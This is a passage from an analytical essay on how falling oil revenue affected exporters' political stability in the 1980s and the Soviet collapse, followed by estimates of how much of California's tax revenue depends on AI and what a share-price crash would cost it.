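Vlaskamp noted unrest or political violence in eight of the countries he coded as stable, but considered it unrelated to oil. If all eight counted as unstable, the rate would be 14 of 18 among the low-income, dependent exporters and 5 of 11 among the rest. That gap is much smaller than the original 11 of 18 against 0 of 11, and could arise by chance in so few countries. But counting all eight is too harsh a test, since some of these events, such as the assassination of Egypt's president in 1981, clearly had little to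 do with the oil price. The true gap is probably between the two.

It is hard to tell what oil caused, even for a single event. Vlaskamp calls Nigeria's 1983 coup unrelated to oil when explaining the country's democracy rating, but links it to the struggle over shrinking oil income in his account of the country. Tunisia's bread riots came when the oil price was only about a quarter below its 1980 peak. In Ecuador, an air force general rebelled in March 1986, within weeks of the price crash and before it could have hurt the budget much. He had accused the defence minister of corruption, so oil was at most a minor cause. Ten months later, airmen held the president for 11 hours until he agreed to release the general.

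The threshold for clientelism also depended partly on the outcome. Vlaskamp chose 0.75 because the ratings had a gap near that value and four of the five countries above it had become unstable. Researchers using this method often adjust thresholds after looking at their cases, but this makes a good fit easier to get. A fairer test would apply the same thresholds to another slump, such as that of 2014 to 2016, which Vlaskamp suggests.

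Gabon shows how much depends on this threshold. It had violent protests, attempted coups and a new multiparty system, but V-Dem's experts did not rate it as highly clientelist. Vlaskamp argues that they scored it too low, because other researchers describe President Omar Bongo's government as extremely clientelist. He is probably right about Gabon, but his own case histories also describe clientelist systems in Egypt and Indonesia, which stayed stable. If those two countries also deserve higher scores, the combination becomes less reliable.

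The study also makes errors in classifying Algeria and Iran. The text and results table count Algeria as a low-income, dependent exporter that the glut destabilised, and the appendix describes its protests, coup and civil war. But the truth table, which sorts the countries by their combination of answers, lists Algeria with the stable countries that had higher oil income or lower dependence. It also lists Iran in a group where every country was supposedly destabilised, although Vlaskamp coded Iran as stable.

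Swapping Algeria and Iran would make that part of the truth table consistent with the outcomes, so the two may have changed places by mistake. In the text, however, both have low oil income and high dependence. The error doesn't overturn the main result. With the text's coding, which the table above uses, the three political combinations still cover 10 of the 11 destabilised countries, and their combined consistency is 10 out of 11 (91%) rather than the study's reported 100%.

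Vlaskamp's country histories suggest other reasons why some vulnerable exporters stayed stable, including outside help, early reform and repression, which the four questions don't cover. American aid and lenient creditors helped Egypt. Indonesia reformed its taxes, froze wages and cut subsidies early in the decade, while suppressing opposition. Malaysia exported electronics and did not rely heavily on oil to pay its running costs. Iran's government crushed its rivals and increased its tax income by 95% between 1976 and 1985, while its oil income fell by 42%.

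Many of the political changes happened between 1990 and 1992, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and France was pressing its former colonies to hold elections. Mali and Zambia, which exported no oil, also moved to multiparty politics in those years. A comparison limited to oil exporters can't separate the effect of cheap oil from the effect of the Cold War ending.

### Evidence from larger samples

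Statistical studies cover more countries and years, and on average they find much smaller political effects. In *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*, Smith (2004) examined 107 developing states and found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after he accounted for repression. The most oil-dependent states had more protests during the bust, but their regimes were no more likely to fall.

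This fits the 1980s cases better than it first appears. Most of Vlaskamp's 11 countries had unrest but kept their system of government. Gabon's Bongo and Cameroon's Paul Biya allowed elections and stayed in power. Mexico's ruling party governed for another 12 years after its disputed victory, and democracy survived in Ecuador and in Trinidad and Tobago. After the 1986 crash, only the Soviet Union and Congo clearly lost their ruling systems within a few years, and Congo's old ruler returned to power.

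Smith's result averages boom and bust periods, so it can't show what happens to a state that loses an unusually large share of its income. His sample of developing states also excludes the Soviet Union. Hlavac (2010), in *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, questioned how Smith handled reverse causality between conflict and economic performance, used a democracy index and measured dependence. Reverse causality matters because a war can shrink the non-oil economy and so make a country look more dependent on oil.

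Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* (2012), used the world oil price to get around this problem, since few countries can influence it. They covered 1960 to 2007 and measured each country's shock as

*oil price shock = net oil exports as a share of GDP × change in the logarithm of the oil price*

The same price change therefore counts ten times as much in a country where net oil exports are 10% of GDP as in one where they are 1%. The economists compared these shocks with changes in the Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). They also accounted for events that affected every country in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War.

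One study found that higher oil prices made exporters more democratic. When an oil price rise added one percentage point to growth in income per person, a country's score on the 20-point Polity scale rose by about 0.04 points at first and about 0.4 points in the long run. Among the 44 net exporters alone, the estimated effect was more than 50% larger but less certain.

If price falls have the opposite effect, a halving of the oil price would lower the score of a country with net exports of 10% of GDP by about 0.1 points at first and a little over one point in the long run, which is a small move towards autocracy.

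The main estimates assume that price falls and price rises have equal and opposite effects, and they leave out years when a country's central authority had collapsed or was being rebuilt. They therefore provide little evidence about the worst crises. A lower score also doesn't necessarily indicate instability, because it can mean that a government has tightened its control, and the score rises when an autocracy collapses and open elections follow.

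Two of the economists, Brückner and Ciccone, had earlier found the opposite pattern for drought. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2008) estimated that when poor rainfall temporarily cut incomes in sub-Saharan Africa by 10%, the chance of a transition to democracy rose by 13 percentage points. In the theory they tested, people have less to lose from revolt during a short slump, so rulers offer them political rights. Oil shocks last much longer, and Brückner and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the initial effect on income remained after ten years. Another difference is that drought hurts farmers directly, while cheap oil mainly hurts the government that collects the rent.

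Studies of armed conflict give little reason to expect civil war after a price fall. In 2014 the economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman reported that export price shocks did not affect whether new conflicts broke out in developing countries, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Wars already under way tended to be slightly shorter and less deadly when prices rose, possibly because governments had more money to fight rebels and people had better alternatives to joining them.

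In 2021 Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and conflict. Price changes had no effect on average, but higher oil prices made conflict more likely. One explanation is that expensive oil makes a state or an oil field more valuable to seize. Cheap oil would then make rebellion less rewarding, but it would also leave the government with less money to prevent it. Many of these studies compare districts within a country, so they may miss the effects of a budget crisis that hits the whole country.

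A government at war may have little room to adjust. Ilardo (2021), writing for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, linked falling oil revenue to greater instability in South Sudan, Libya and Iraq. All three had recently been through civil wars, so they show how cheap oil can worsen an existing conflict but can't be used to estimate how often it starts one.

Protest is the outcome with the strongest evidence of a link to oil busts. Regime collapse is much rarer, and studies of large samples have not found that oil busts make it more common. These findings are averages, so countries like Algeria, with large populations, little savings and no other large source of revenue, could still face serious crises.

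### Why rich exporters with few citizens usually survived

None of the Gulf monarchies fell in the 1980s, even though some lost a larger share of their income than Algeria or Venezuela did. Qatar was the only one of the five highly clientelist countries in Vlaskamp's study that stayed stable, and the only one with high oil income per person. Its reserves in 1987 were only about $1 billion, but it had fewer than 400,000 residents, so this came to at least $2,500 each.

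High income per person didn't always last through the slump. Saudi Arabia earned $18 billion to $19 billion from oil in 1986, or about $1,400 per resident, which was below the $2,000 threshold Vlaskamp used to identify vulnerable countries. He classified borderline countries by their income before the crash. The kingdom stood out in 1986 because of its earlier savings. Its reserves were worth about $7,000 per resident on the official figures, or about $2,000 on the lowest estimate of what it could spend. Gabon, by contrast, had almost exhausted its reserves by 1987.

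The Gulf states also had many foreign workers and contractors, who had little political power and could lose their right to stay. Kuwait aimed its spending cuts at non-citizens and dropped plans for new charges and taxes when citizens objected. It had also finished most of its basic infrastructure, produced oil very cheaply and earned income from investments abroad. The United Arab Emirates cut mainly capital spending, while Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, kept supporting the others. In Algeria most public-sector workers were citizens, so the government could not cut the wage bill without hurting people who could protest in the streets.

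Repression also helped rulers survive, as did American military support for several in the Gulf. Libya's oil revenue fell from $21 billion in 1981 to $5.4 billion in 1986, and shortages led to public criticism of the state-run economy. Muammar Gaddafi had some reserves, eased restrictions on private trade and kept control of the army. Most rich exporters had savings, foreign workers and strong security forces at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

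The government of Norway, a rich democracy, fell in May 1986 when the prime minister, Kåre Willoch, lost a confidence vote over a plan to raise petrol charges. The opposition took office peacefully, and Vlaskamp reasonably treats the change of government as normal politics.

Kuwait's rulers survived the slump at home, but it also strained Iraq's finances, which was part of the reason Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had come out of its war with Iran in 1988 with oil revenue of $11 billion a year, half its 1980 level. It owed more than half its foreign debt to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which wanted repayment. Vlaskamp coded Iraq as stable because Saddam remained in firm control.

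## Whether falling oil revenue hastened the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union was the only one of the 29 oil exporters in Vlaskamp's study that ceased to exist. It dissolved in December 1991, almost six years after the oil price halved. Economists and historians disagree about how much the lost oil money contributed, partly because they are often discussing different shortages. The Soviet government was short of both roubles and dollars, but it could print only roubles.

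### Grain, cities and oil

Yegor Gaidar's 2006 lecture *The Soviet Collapse* is the best-known case that falling oil revenue hastened the collapse. Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy just after the Soviet Union dissolved, begins his argument with grain.

Farm productivity fell sharply after Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms around 1930. Nikita Khrushchev raised the harvest in the 1950s by ploughing up new land, but suitable land soon ran out. From the 1960s until the late 1980s, the amount of grain the state obtained from the farms stayed at about 65 million tons a year, while the urban population grew by 80 million.

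The government made up the difference with imports. In 1963 it spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of foreign grain. Russia had been the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union came to import more grain than Japan and China combined.

The Soviet Union needed hard currency to buy foreign grain. Japan paid for its food imports by selling machinery and other manufactured goods, but few Western buyers wanted Soviet machines, so the Soviet Union sold oil and gas. Production in Western Siberia rose twelvefold between 1970 and 1982, while the world price soared. Gaidar recounts that the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, used to telephone the head of the region's oil industry and ask for 3 million tons above the plan because bread was so short.

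Estimates of oil's share of Soviet hard currency earnings vary. American Affairs' *Lessons of the Fall* gives 80%, a figure from the historian Stephen Kotkin, while the *Review of the Soviet oil industry in 1985* gives about 60% of the revenue from Western countries. The figures may refer to different years or treat gas differently.

### Three remedies and a search for loans

After Saudi Arabia gave up defending the oil price in September 1985, Gaidar says, the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year. In his account its leaders had three ways to adjust, and rejected all of them:

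- They could stop bartering oil and gas with Eastern Europe and charge hard currency. This would have meant giving up the empire the Soviet Union had won in the Second World War, and a leader who proposed it in 1985 would have risked his job.
- They could cut food imports by $20 billion. Gaidar thinks this would have required rationing as severe as in wartime, and that the system would not have lasted a month.
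- They could cut the arms industry. Many cities lived entirely off weapons factories, so regional and industrial leaders would have resisted.

The government borrowed instead, which was easy at first because its credit was good. In 1989 it tried to get a large loan from a group of 300 banks. Only five agreed, and they would have supplied a twentieth of the money it needed. Deutsche Bank and other lenders told the government that it would have to ask Western governments, which might lend for political reasons.

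Gaidar argues that this made using force very costly. Gorbachev hoped for at least $100 billion in Western credits, which he could not expect to get if Soviet troops crushed the Solidarity movement in Poland. When the army tried to regain control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments made it clear that he would lose the credits if he used more force, but without force he could not stop the republics from leaving.

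Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, and it failed within three days. In November the state's foreign trade bank reported that it had run out of hard currency.

Gaidar had a personal stake in this history, because many Russians believed that reformers like him had wrecked a strong country, and he wanted to show that it was bankrupt before they took over. He was also warning Russia's government to save its windfall in 2006, when oil prices were high again. His account relies heavily on Soviet documents, which are good evidence of what officials feared, but his estimate of the oil loss is much weaker.

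### Checking the $20 billion

A lower oil price reduces a country's dollar income only on the oil it sells for dollars:

*hard currency lost = barrels sold for hard currency × fall in price*

In September 1986 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was selling 1.3 million barrels of oil a day for hard currency (CIA, *Implications of the Decline in Soviet Hard Currency Earnings*, 1986). That volume is consistent with an estimate by Stern, a specialist in Soviet energy, that each dollar off the oil price cost the country about $450 million a year. The agencies expected the average Soviet price to fall from $28 to $18 a barrel. The world price fell by more, to an average of about $14 in 1986.

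| Calculation | Barrels a day | Fall in price | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's volume and forecast price | 1.3 million | $10 | $4.7 billion |
| CIA's volume, fall in the world price | 1.3 million | $14 | $6.6 billion |
| Stern's rule, fall in the world price | 1.2 million (implied) | $14 | $6.3 billion |
| All Soviet oil exports, at world prices | Just under 4 million | $14 | About $20 billion |

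The likely loss was therefore $5 billion to $7 billion a year, at most about a third of Gaidar's $20 billion. Even measured from the 1980 peak of $37 a barrel, it would have been only about $11 billion. Hard-currency oil exports averaged $15 billion a year from 1982 to 1984, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1988), a study of the Soviet budget, so even losing all of them would have cost the country less than $20 billion a year.

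Gaidar may have counted every barrel exported. MEES's *USSR's Oil Exports Rise while China's Decline* (1988) puts total exports at just under 4 million barrels a day in 1987, and at that volume a price fall of $14 a barrel comes to about $20 billion a year. But much of this oil went to allies that paid in goods. As the price fell, the Soviet Union eventually received fewer goods for that oil, a real loss, but one that did not reduce the dollars available for grain.

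A loss of $5 billion to $7 billion was still serious. At 1986 prices, $5 billion would have bought about 50 million tons of wheat, more than three-quarters of what the state obtained from its own farms in a year. The dollar was also falling. The Soviet Union priced about two-thirds of its exports in dollars but made some 70% of its hard-currency purchases in other currencies, so its earnings bought less. The intelligence agencies thought the country would be able to import a third less from 1986 to 1990 than in 1984, after allowing for the falling dollar, weaker arms sales and an expected fall in oil output.

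With a smaller loss, Gaidar's three remedies look less hopeless. In 1984 the Soviet Union could import about $27 billion of goods for hard currency, so cutting food imports by $20 billion would have been extreme. The agencies thought the government could halve its hard-currency spending on farm goods from its early-1980s level while food production per person still grew slightly, provided the weather was average and grain stayed cheap.

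The Soviet government had already tried the first remedy on a small scale. In 1982 it cut oil deliveries to Eastern Europe by 131,000 barrels a day, from a peak of 1.6 million, which helped it sell $1.5 billion more oil for hard currency, the CIA found. Selling the remaining 1.5 million barrels a day in the West at $14 a barrel would have earned about $7.5 billion a year, enough to cover the loss. But that much extra oil would have pushed the price down further, and the intelligence agencies expected even modest cuts in deliveries to strain Eastern Europe's economies and weaken its governments.

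Cutting military spending would at first have done little to ease the Soviet Union's shortage of hard currency. Weapons factories seldom needed Western parts, so closing one would have saved steel, labour and roubles but hardly any dollars. The savings would have helped the rouble budget, and the factories might eventually have made goods that foreigners would buy.

### Borrowing time

The Soviet Union also had a buffer in 1986. It held about $12 billion in Western banks and owed $26 billion, a modest debt for an economy of its size. The CIA thought it had another 2,800 tons of gold, worth about $36 billion. That was probably a large overestimate, since Soviet officials announced in 1991 that only about 240 tons were left. The bank deposits alone equalled about two years of lost oil income, a buffer that Nigeria did not have.

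Soviet officials responded slowly to the fall in oil earnings. Earnings fell by a fifth in 1985, but trade officials kept signing contracts for large projects through the summer and early autumn. The CIA's *USSR* (1986), a study of the hard currency shortage, suggests they may have blamed a harsh winter and production delays and expected earnings to recover. The government borrowed another $6.5 billion from Western banks that year and did not begin to cut purchases broadly until early 1986.

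Oil income fell again at the end of the decade, this time because the country had less oil to sell. Crude exports dropped from nearly 2.9 million barrels a day in 1988 to 2.2 million in 1990, and officials expected only 1.4 million in 1991, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Union Oil Sector Outlook Grows Bleaker Still*. The journal's *Soviet Oil Export Volume, Revenues Slide* (1991) reported that lower oil revenue helped produce a record trade deficit in 1990 and that the government fell behind on its foreign bills.

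The world oil price rose in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, so most exporters earned more that year, but Soviet export volumes fell. This was partly because old fields were filling with water, which the CIA had expected to reduce output. The economy was also breaking down, which made it harder for oil producers to get the equipment and transport they needed, so this later loss of exports was partly a result of the collapse.

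### Vodka, food subsidies and printed money

Critics of the oil explanation mostly discuss the rouble budget. Its official accounts nearly always showed a surplus because the government counted central bank loans as revenue. The CIA excluded those loans and estimated that the deficit rose from 11 billion roubles (1.4% of national output) in 1984 to 64 billion (7.4%) in 1987.

The government covered most of this deficit by creating money. It also fixed most shop prices, so the extra money mainly caused queues and empty shelves, though prices rose in the markets where farmers could sell freely. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty interviewed 327 emigrants about food supplies in Soviet cities in late 1987, and about half reported that butter and sugar were rationed.

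The government caused some of the revenue loss itself. In May 1985 Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking, even though the state made large sums from taxes on alcohol. In *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* (2014), Chris Miller, a historian of the Soviet economy, puts the first-year loss at 15 billion roubles, about the same as the loss from cheaper oil. He also writes that liquor sales fell by 80%, which looks too high because the CIA found that alcohol revenue fell by only about 30%.

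Gorbachev told party leaders in February 1988 that the campaign had cost the state more than 37 billion roubles over three years. That is about 12 billion a year, somewhat less than Miller's figure.

The campaign improved people's health, but it moved much of the alcohol trade to illegal distillers. Police arrested 390,000 people for making moonshine over most of 1987, compared with fewer than 70,000 in 1985. Distillers bought or stole so much sugar that it became scarce. By the spring of 1988 the leadership was considering longer opening hours for liquor shops, and an article in the government newspaper *Izvestiya* argued that public grumbling was more dangerous than drunkenness.

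Of the cases in these chapters, this one most closely resembles an AI shutdown, in which a government would close off a source of its own revenue. Soviet leaders accepted a large loss of revenue to protect the public from harm, but within three years they were considering a retreat. They had not planned how to replace the money, and illegal production had undone some of the benefit.

Rising spending damaged the budget even more. Spending grew by a record 30 billion roubles in 1986, while revenue barely grew. Gorbachev raised state investment by 10% that year to modernise industry. Food subsidies grew from 24 billion roubles in 1980 to 58 billion in 1986, about 7% of national output, because the state paid farms more without charging shoppers more. By 1990 these subsidies had reached 15% of GDP, according to IMF calculations that Miller cites.

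Miller estimates that lost oil revenue accounts for at most a quarter of the worsening in the budget, and lost alcohol revenue for about as much, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Soviet Socialism with Chinese Characterisics* (2017). The CIA's figures are roughly consistent with this. The deficit grew by 53 billion roubles between 1984 and 1987, so a loss of 15 billion roubles from either oil or alcohol would explain 28% of the increase. Most of the rest came from higher spending.

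### Lobbies or reforms

Miller attributes the spending to the power of three lobbies: the military industry, agriculture, and oil and gas. Gorbachev wanted market reforms like China's, but he could not push them through without buying off the ministries and enterprises that stood to lose. At the height of his investment drive, farm investment rose 16% while farm output fell 8%.

In *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, a review of Miller's book on the collapse, Sergei Guriev broadly accepts this argument and adds that Soviet leaders understood little economics. He reports Miller's deficit figures as 2% of GDP in 1985, 10% in 1990 and over 30% in 1991. The figures come from a World Bank report, and Miller warns that other researchers dispute them. Soviet budget data were so secret that in 1982 Yuri Andropov refused to show the budget to Gorbachev, who was already a senior party official.

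Guriev also reports that foreign debt rose from 30% of GDP in 1985 to 80% in 1991. These ratios are very uncertain because they depend on the exchange rate, and the rouble had no free market price.

Other historians put more blame on the reforms. Reviews in History's *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* objects that Miller repeats Gorbachev's excuse that opponents blocked his reforms. The government did carry out the main reforms. Under the 1987 enterprise law, managers turned down state orders and produced fewer, more expensive goods, which reduced tax revenue. The review adds that debt and inflation had troubled the Soviet Union for decades, so they cannot by themselves explain why it collapsed when it did.

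Vladislav Zubok, in his 2021 history *Collapse*, also blames Gorbachev's reforms more than the problems they were meant to solve. Kotkin calls the earlier Soviet Union "lethargically stable". According to American Affairs, the enterprise law let managers set up their own banks and borrow from them. Managers could also sell state property to themselves or their partners at low official prices, then resell it at market prices and keep the money abroad.

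The enterprise law can't explain the first large deficits, because it took effect only in 1988 and the deficit had already passed 7% in 1987. Gorbachev's decisions on investment and alcohol contributed to that earlier increase. The law better explains the output and revenue lost in the Soviet Union's last years. In 1991 the deficit grew much worse because Russia and other republics withheld taxes from the central government. The deficit of over 30% was thus partly a sign that the state was already breaking up.

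Barnes (2011) asks why so many scholars came to accept the oil explanation, since oil had played only a small part in most studies of the Soviet economy and its breakdown. He noticed the change as analysts began to describe Russia as a rentier state. Miller adds that the explanation is useful to officials who want the state to control Russia's oil companies. These are good reasons to examine the explanation closely, but its political usefulness doesn't make it wrong.

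### How the two shortages met

Much of the disagreement between Gaidar and Miller disappears once the rouble deficit and the dollar shortage are treated separately. Even if oil caused a quarter of the rise in the deficit, it could still have caused most of the dollar shortage. Ending the campaign against alcohol would have brought back billions of roubles, but neither that nor printing more roubles would have supplied the dollars needed to buy American wheat.

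The shortages still made each other worse. The state bought foreign consumer goods cheaply and sold them at home at a large markup, so when it cut these imports to save dollars, it also lost roubles. Gorbachev said revenue from imported goods was 9 billion roubles lower in 1987 than in 1985. The CIA calculated that foreign loans spent on consumer goods would bring in three or four times their value in domestic revenue. Soviet officials resisted such borrowing because they did not want to become indebted like Poland.

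Printing roubles also worsened the food shortage. When shops had little to sell, farms and factories had less reason to sell their products for roubles. The 1990 harvest was one of the largest in Soviet history, yet deliveries to the big cities failed. In March 1991 Anatoly Chernyaev, a close aide to Gorbachev, feared famine by June if the government could not find grain. Gaidar is right that the government badly needed imports by then, but this was partly because farms were no longer willing to sell for roubles.

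### Did Washington arrange the price fall?

Some writers claim that the Reagan administration persuaded Saudi Arabia to flood the market to bankrupt the Soviet Union. The Toynbee Prize Foundation reports that Miller doubts this. Gaidar offers a possible motive for the Saudis, who wanted American protection after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. But that motive isn't evidence of a deal, and supporting the oil price had cost Saudi Arabia most of its oil revenue, which was a much simpler reason to stop.

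The price fall also hurt American oil producers and the banks that had lent to them. In April 1986 Vice President George Bush travelled to Saudi Arabia and spoke publicly about the need for a more stable price. That September the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet dollar shortage gave the West no large opportunities for leverage. Their analysts might not have known about a secret agreement, so this conclusion doesn't rule one out, but the Saudi decision can be explained without one.

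### What oil can explain

Cheap oil alone probably did not cause the Soviet collapse. Mexico, Nigeria and Algeria relied heavily on oil, had smaller reserves and survived as states. Communist governments also fell in Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which imported oil, although Gaidar would reply that they fell because Soviet troops did not intervene. Falling oil prices also do not by themselves explain the emergence of alternatives to the Soviet government, including the nationalist movements in the republics and Boris Yeltsin as a rival leader in Russia.

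The case that oil hastened the collapse is stronger. If the Soviet Union had kept earning $28 a barrel on the oil it exported for hard currency from 1986 to 1990, it would have received roughly $24 billion to $33 billion more. The economist Stanley Fischer, later a senior IMF official, thought $20 billion to $30 billion would be enough to help the country in 1991. With the extra oil income, the government could have avoided much of its borrowing and reached 1989 with better credit.

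This calculation probably overstates what higher prices would have achieved. OPEC could not have held the price at $28 for long, and the government might have spent the money as it had spent earlier windfalls. The CIA's *Projections of the Soviet Hard Currency Position* (1985), written before the Saudi decision, forecast that imports would decline slightly through 1990 even in an optimistic scenario for oil and gas exports. The price crash probably brought a dollar crisis forward by an unknown number of years.

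The evidence that lost oil income narrowed the leaders' choices is stronger. By 1989 the banks had refused to lend, and several Soviet agencies were urging the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to obtain politically motivated loans at any cost. A government with plenty of dollars would have had less to fear from Western anger over Poland or the Baltic republics.

Gorbachev also had reasons besides money for holding back. Guriev notes that Gorbachev had decided not to use force against protesters, and a different leader with the same debts might have accepted the loss of Western loans. In 1986 the intelligence agencies expected the dollar shortage to bring no major change in foreign policy. Major changes did follow, but that does not prove the shortage caused them.

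The credits Gorbachev was trying to protect were also much smaller than he had hoped. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Saudi Arabia each provided $1 billion or $2 billion, according to American Affairs. The United States avoided committing clearly, and its treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, said he wanted reform to make the Soviet Union "a third-rate power". Western leaders turned Gorbachev down at a meeting in London in July 1991.

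The plotters who tried to replace Gorbachev in August 1991 had no better way to pay the state's bills. Gaidar asks where they would have found grain for the cities or a government willing to lend to them. Miller thinks they could not have cut the spending that was ruining the budget, because their committee included representatives of collective farms and state enterprises.

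## How much government revenue comes from AI

Finance ministries usually know how much of their revenue comes from oil, because oil companies pay royalties and special taxes that appear separately in the accounts. No large government reports its AI revenue this way. That revenue comes through ordinary taxes on profits, pay and shares, so anyone who wants a total has to estimate it.

AI-derived revenue is the difference between two amounts, and a government can observe only the first:

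*AI-derived revenue = revenue now − revenue if AI systems stopped running*

This leaves out much of the tax that technology companies pay, since Apple, for example, would still sell phones if advanced AI didn't exist. It also includes tax from people outside the industry. A retired teacher who sells Nvidia shares at a profit pays AI-derived tax, and so does an electrician who wires data centres. In the electrician's case, only the tax beyond what he would pay after finding other work counts.

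### Where the money comes from

Companies publish the tax they owe on their profits but don't break it down by product. An outsider can estimate the AI part only by assuming that AI's share of the tax equals its share of sales. AI companies that are still losing money pay little or no tax on profits. In the United States, the AI boom can temporarily reduce corporate tax, because since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $10 billion on chips can cut that year's federal tax by up to $2.1 billion, though it will have less to deduct later.

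Income tax on employees is easier to trace. Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which count as taxable pay once the employee fully owns them. Other shareholders pay capital gains tax, but only when they sell. Tax returns record the gains but not how much of the rise in a share price was due to AI.

Local governments collect property tax on data centres and know quite precisely how much it raises. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters, data centres supply more than a third of the county's general revenue. But many of these buildings mainly store files and run websites, so a large share of the money doesn't come from AI. Sales taxes bring in less than one would expect from the amount spent on equipment, because Virginia and many other states exempt those purchases.

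Export levies and dividends from state shareholdings are the easiest AI revenues to count, and they are still small. Tax on the extra output AI produces in other industries is the hardest to count, and it could eventually become the largest part of AI-derived revenue. A law firm that uses AI to take on more cases may pay more tax, but nobody can observe what it would have earned without AI.

### California's share-price windfall

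California publishes the best evidence on AI-derived revenue, and it is unusually exposed to a fall in that revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, expects the personal income tax to raise $152.4 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year. That is about three-fifths of the money in the General Fund, the state's main operating account. The Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025) reported that the top 1% of earners pay nearly half of the income tax. Much of their income depends on share prices.

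Californians realised $287 billion of capital gains in 2025, more than double the $131 billion of 2023, according to estimates in the California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* (2026). These gains equalled 8% of personal income, a level they had reached in only three earlier periods in thirty years. After each period, financial markets fell by at least a fifth and capital gains dropped substantially.

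The LAO estimated that tax on shares paid to staff at a dozen or so large technology companies made up about 10% of the income tax employers withheld in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). The companies include Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell AI chips, but also PayPal and Intuit, so the whole 10% can't be attributed to AI. The rise of almost four percentage points is probably closer to AI's contribution.

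There are three rough ways to estimate how much California now collects each year because of AI:

- In November 2025 the LAO put the gain from AI share prices at about $11 billion.
- The Department of Finance raised its income tax forecast for three fiscal years by $36.7 billion in January 2026 and another $15.7 billion in May, mostly because of the stock market. Together that is about $17 billion a year.
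- Income tax revenue grew by nearly 50% in three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), which was about twice the normal rate. If it had grown by 25%, it would have raised about $25 billion less in 2025–26.

The first two figures may be too low because they measure how far revenue beat earlier forecasts, which already included some AI gains. The third is probably too high because the three years began in a slump after the 2022 market fall, so some of the growth was recovery. A reasonable estimate is therefore $11 billion to $25 billion a year, or 4% to 10% of General Fund revenue.

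Almost all of this money comes from personal income tax. The Department of Finance raised its corporation tax forecast by only $1.7 billion in January and lowered it by $1.6 billion in May, excluding the effect of a tax arrangement that shifts payments between the two taxes. California is therefore taxing investors' expectations of future AI profits much more than companies' current profits.

Forecasters keep revising these numbers. In May the LAO raised its three-year forecast for the main taxes by $25 billion, almost entirely because of AI, CalTax (2026) reported, while the Department of Finance raised its own by about $16.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) reports that by November revenue was running $11 billion above the June estimates. The Department of Finance had not counted possible share offerings by Anthropic,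 OpenAI and SpaceX, which could bring in more.

California has already committed much of the windfall. Its constitution sends part of any extra revenue to schools and reserves, and these rules took up about $10 billion of the $11 billion gain in 2025. General Fund spending has risen from $146 billion in 2019–20 to a proposed $248 billion in 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition* page. Even in a boom, the state spends more than it collects. Procyclical spending like this trapped oil exporters, though California starts with a much broader tax base.

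The LAO's November 2026 outlook also indicates how much the state budget depends on share prices. Without a crash, the LAO expects a deficit of about $15 billion in 2028–29. If the market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, it expects a deficit of about $35 billion in 2028–29 and in each of the next two years, Riquelmy reported in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*. The crash would widen the deficit by about $20 billion a year. The state would probably lose more than that in revenue, because the amount it must spend on schools falls when revenue does.

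California could not cover this for long. The May budget plan left nearly $20 billion in reserves, and the state still owes about $30 billion that it borrowed during past shortfalls. Voters have since raised the limit on the main rainy-day fund from 10% to 20% of tax revenue, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026), but the state still has to find the money to put in it. Ann Hollingshead, an LAO analyst, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that markets can fall within hours or days, while the state plans its budget about 18 months ahead.

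### What happened after the dot-com crash

California has lost this kind of revenue before. Income from capital gains and employee stock options rose from $25 billion in 1994 to over $200 billion in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Taxes on that income brought the state more than $17 billion in 2000–01, over 22% of General Fund revenue, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Fiscal Outlook* (2001).

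Then technology shares fell. Cisco, which makes network equipment, dropped from $77 a share in March 2000 to $17 in October 2001. California's tax revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by 66% in one year, to under $6 billion, according to a Legislative Analyst's Office analysis quoted in San José State University's *21st Century Taxation*. The loss of more than $11 billion equalled about 14% of the previous year's General Fund revenue.

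Other counts differ. Reason's *Taxing Problem* (2003) puts the low point at $4.6 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *State Expects Tech Sector Losses to Hurt* (2002) reported that revenue had fallen by almost half, but that figure also covered bonuses, which probably held up better than share gains.

Revenue fell so steeply partly because the state taxes the gain and not the whole share price. Suppose an employee has an option to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each. If the shares trade at $30, using the option produces $20,000 of taxable income. If the price halves to $15, taxable income falls by three-quarters, to $5,000, and below $10 there is nothing to tax. Oil rents fall faster than the oil price for the same reason.

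Many investors had also sold in 2000 to secure their profits. This raised tax revenue that year but left investors with fewer gains to realise later.

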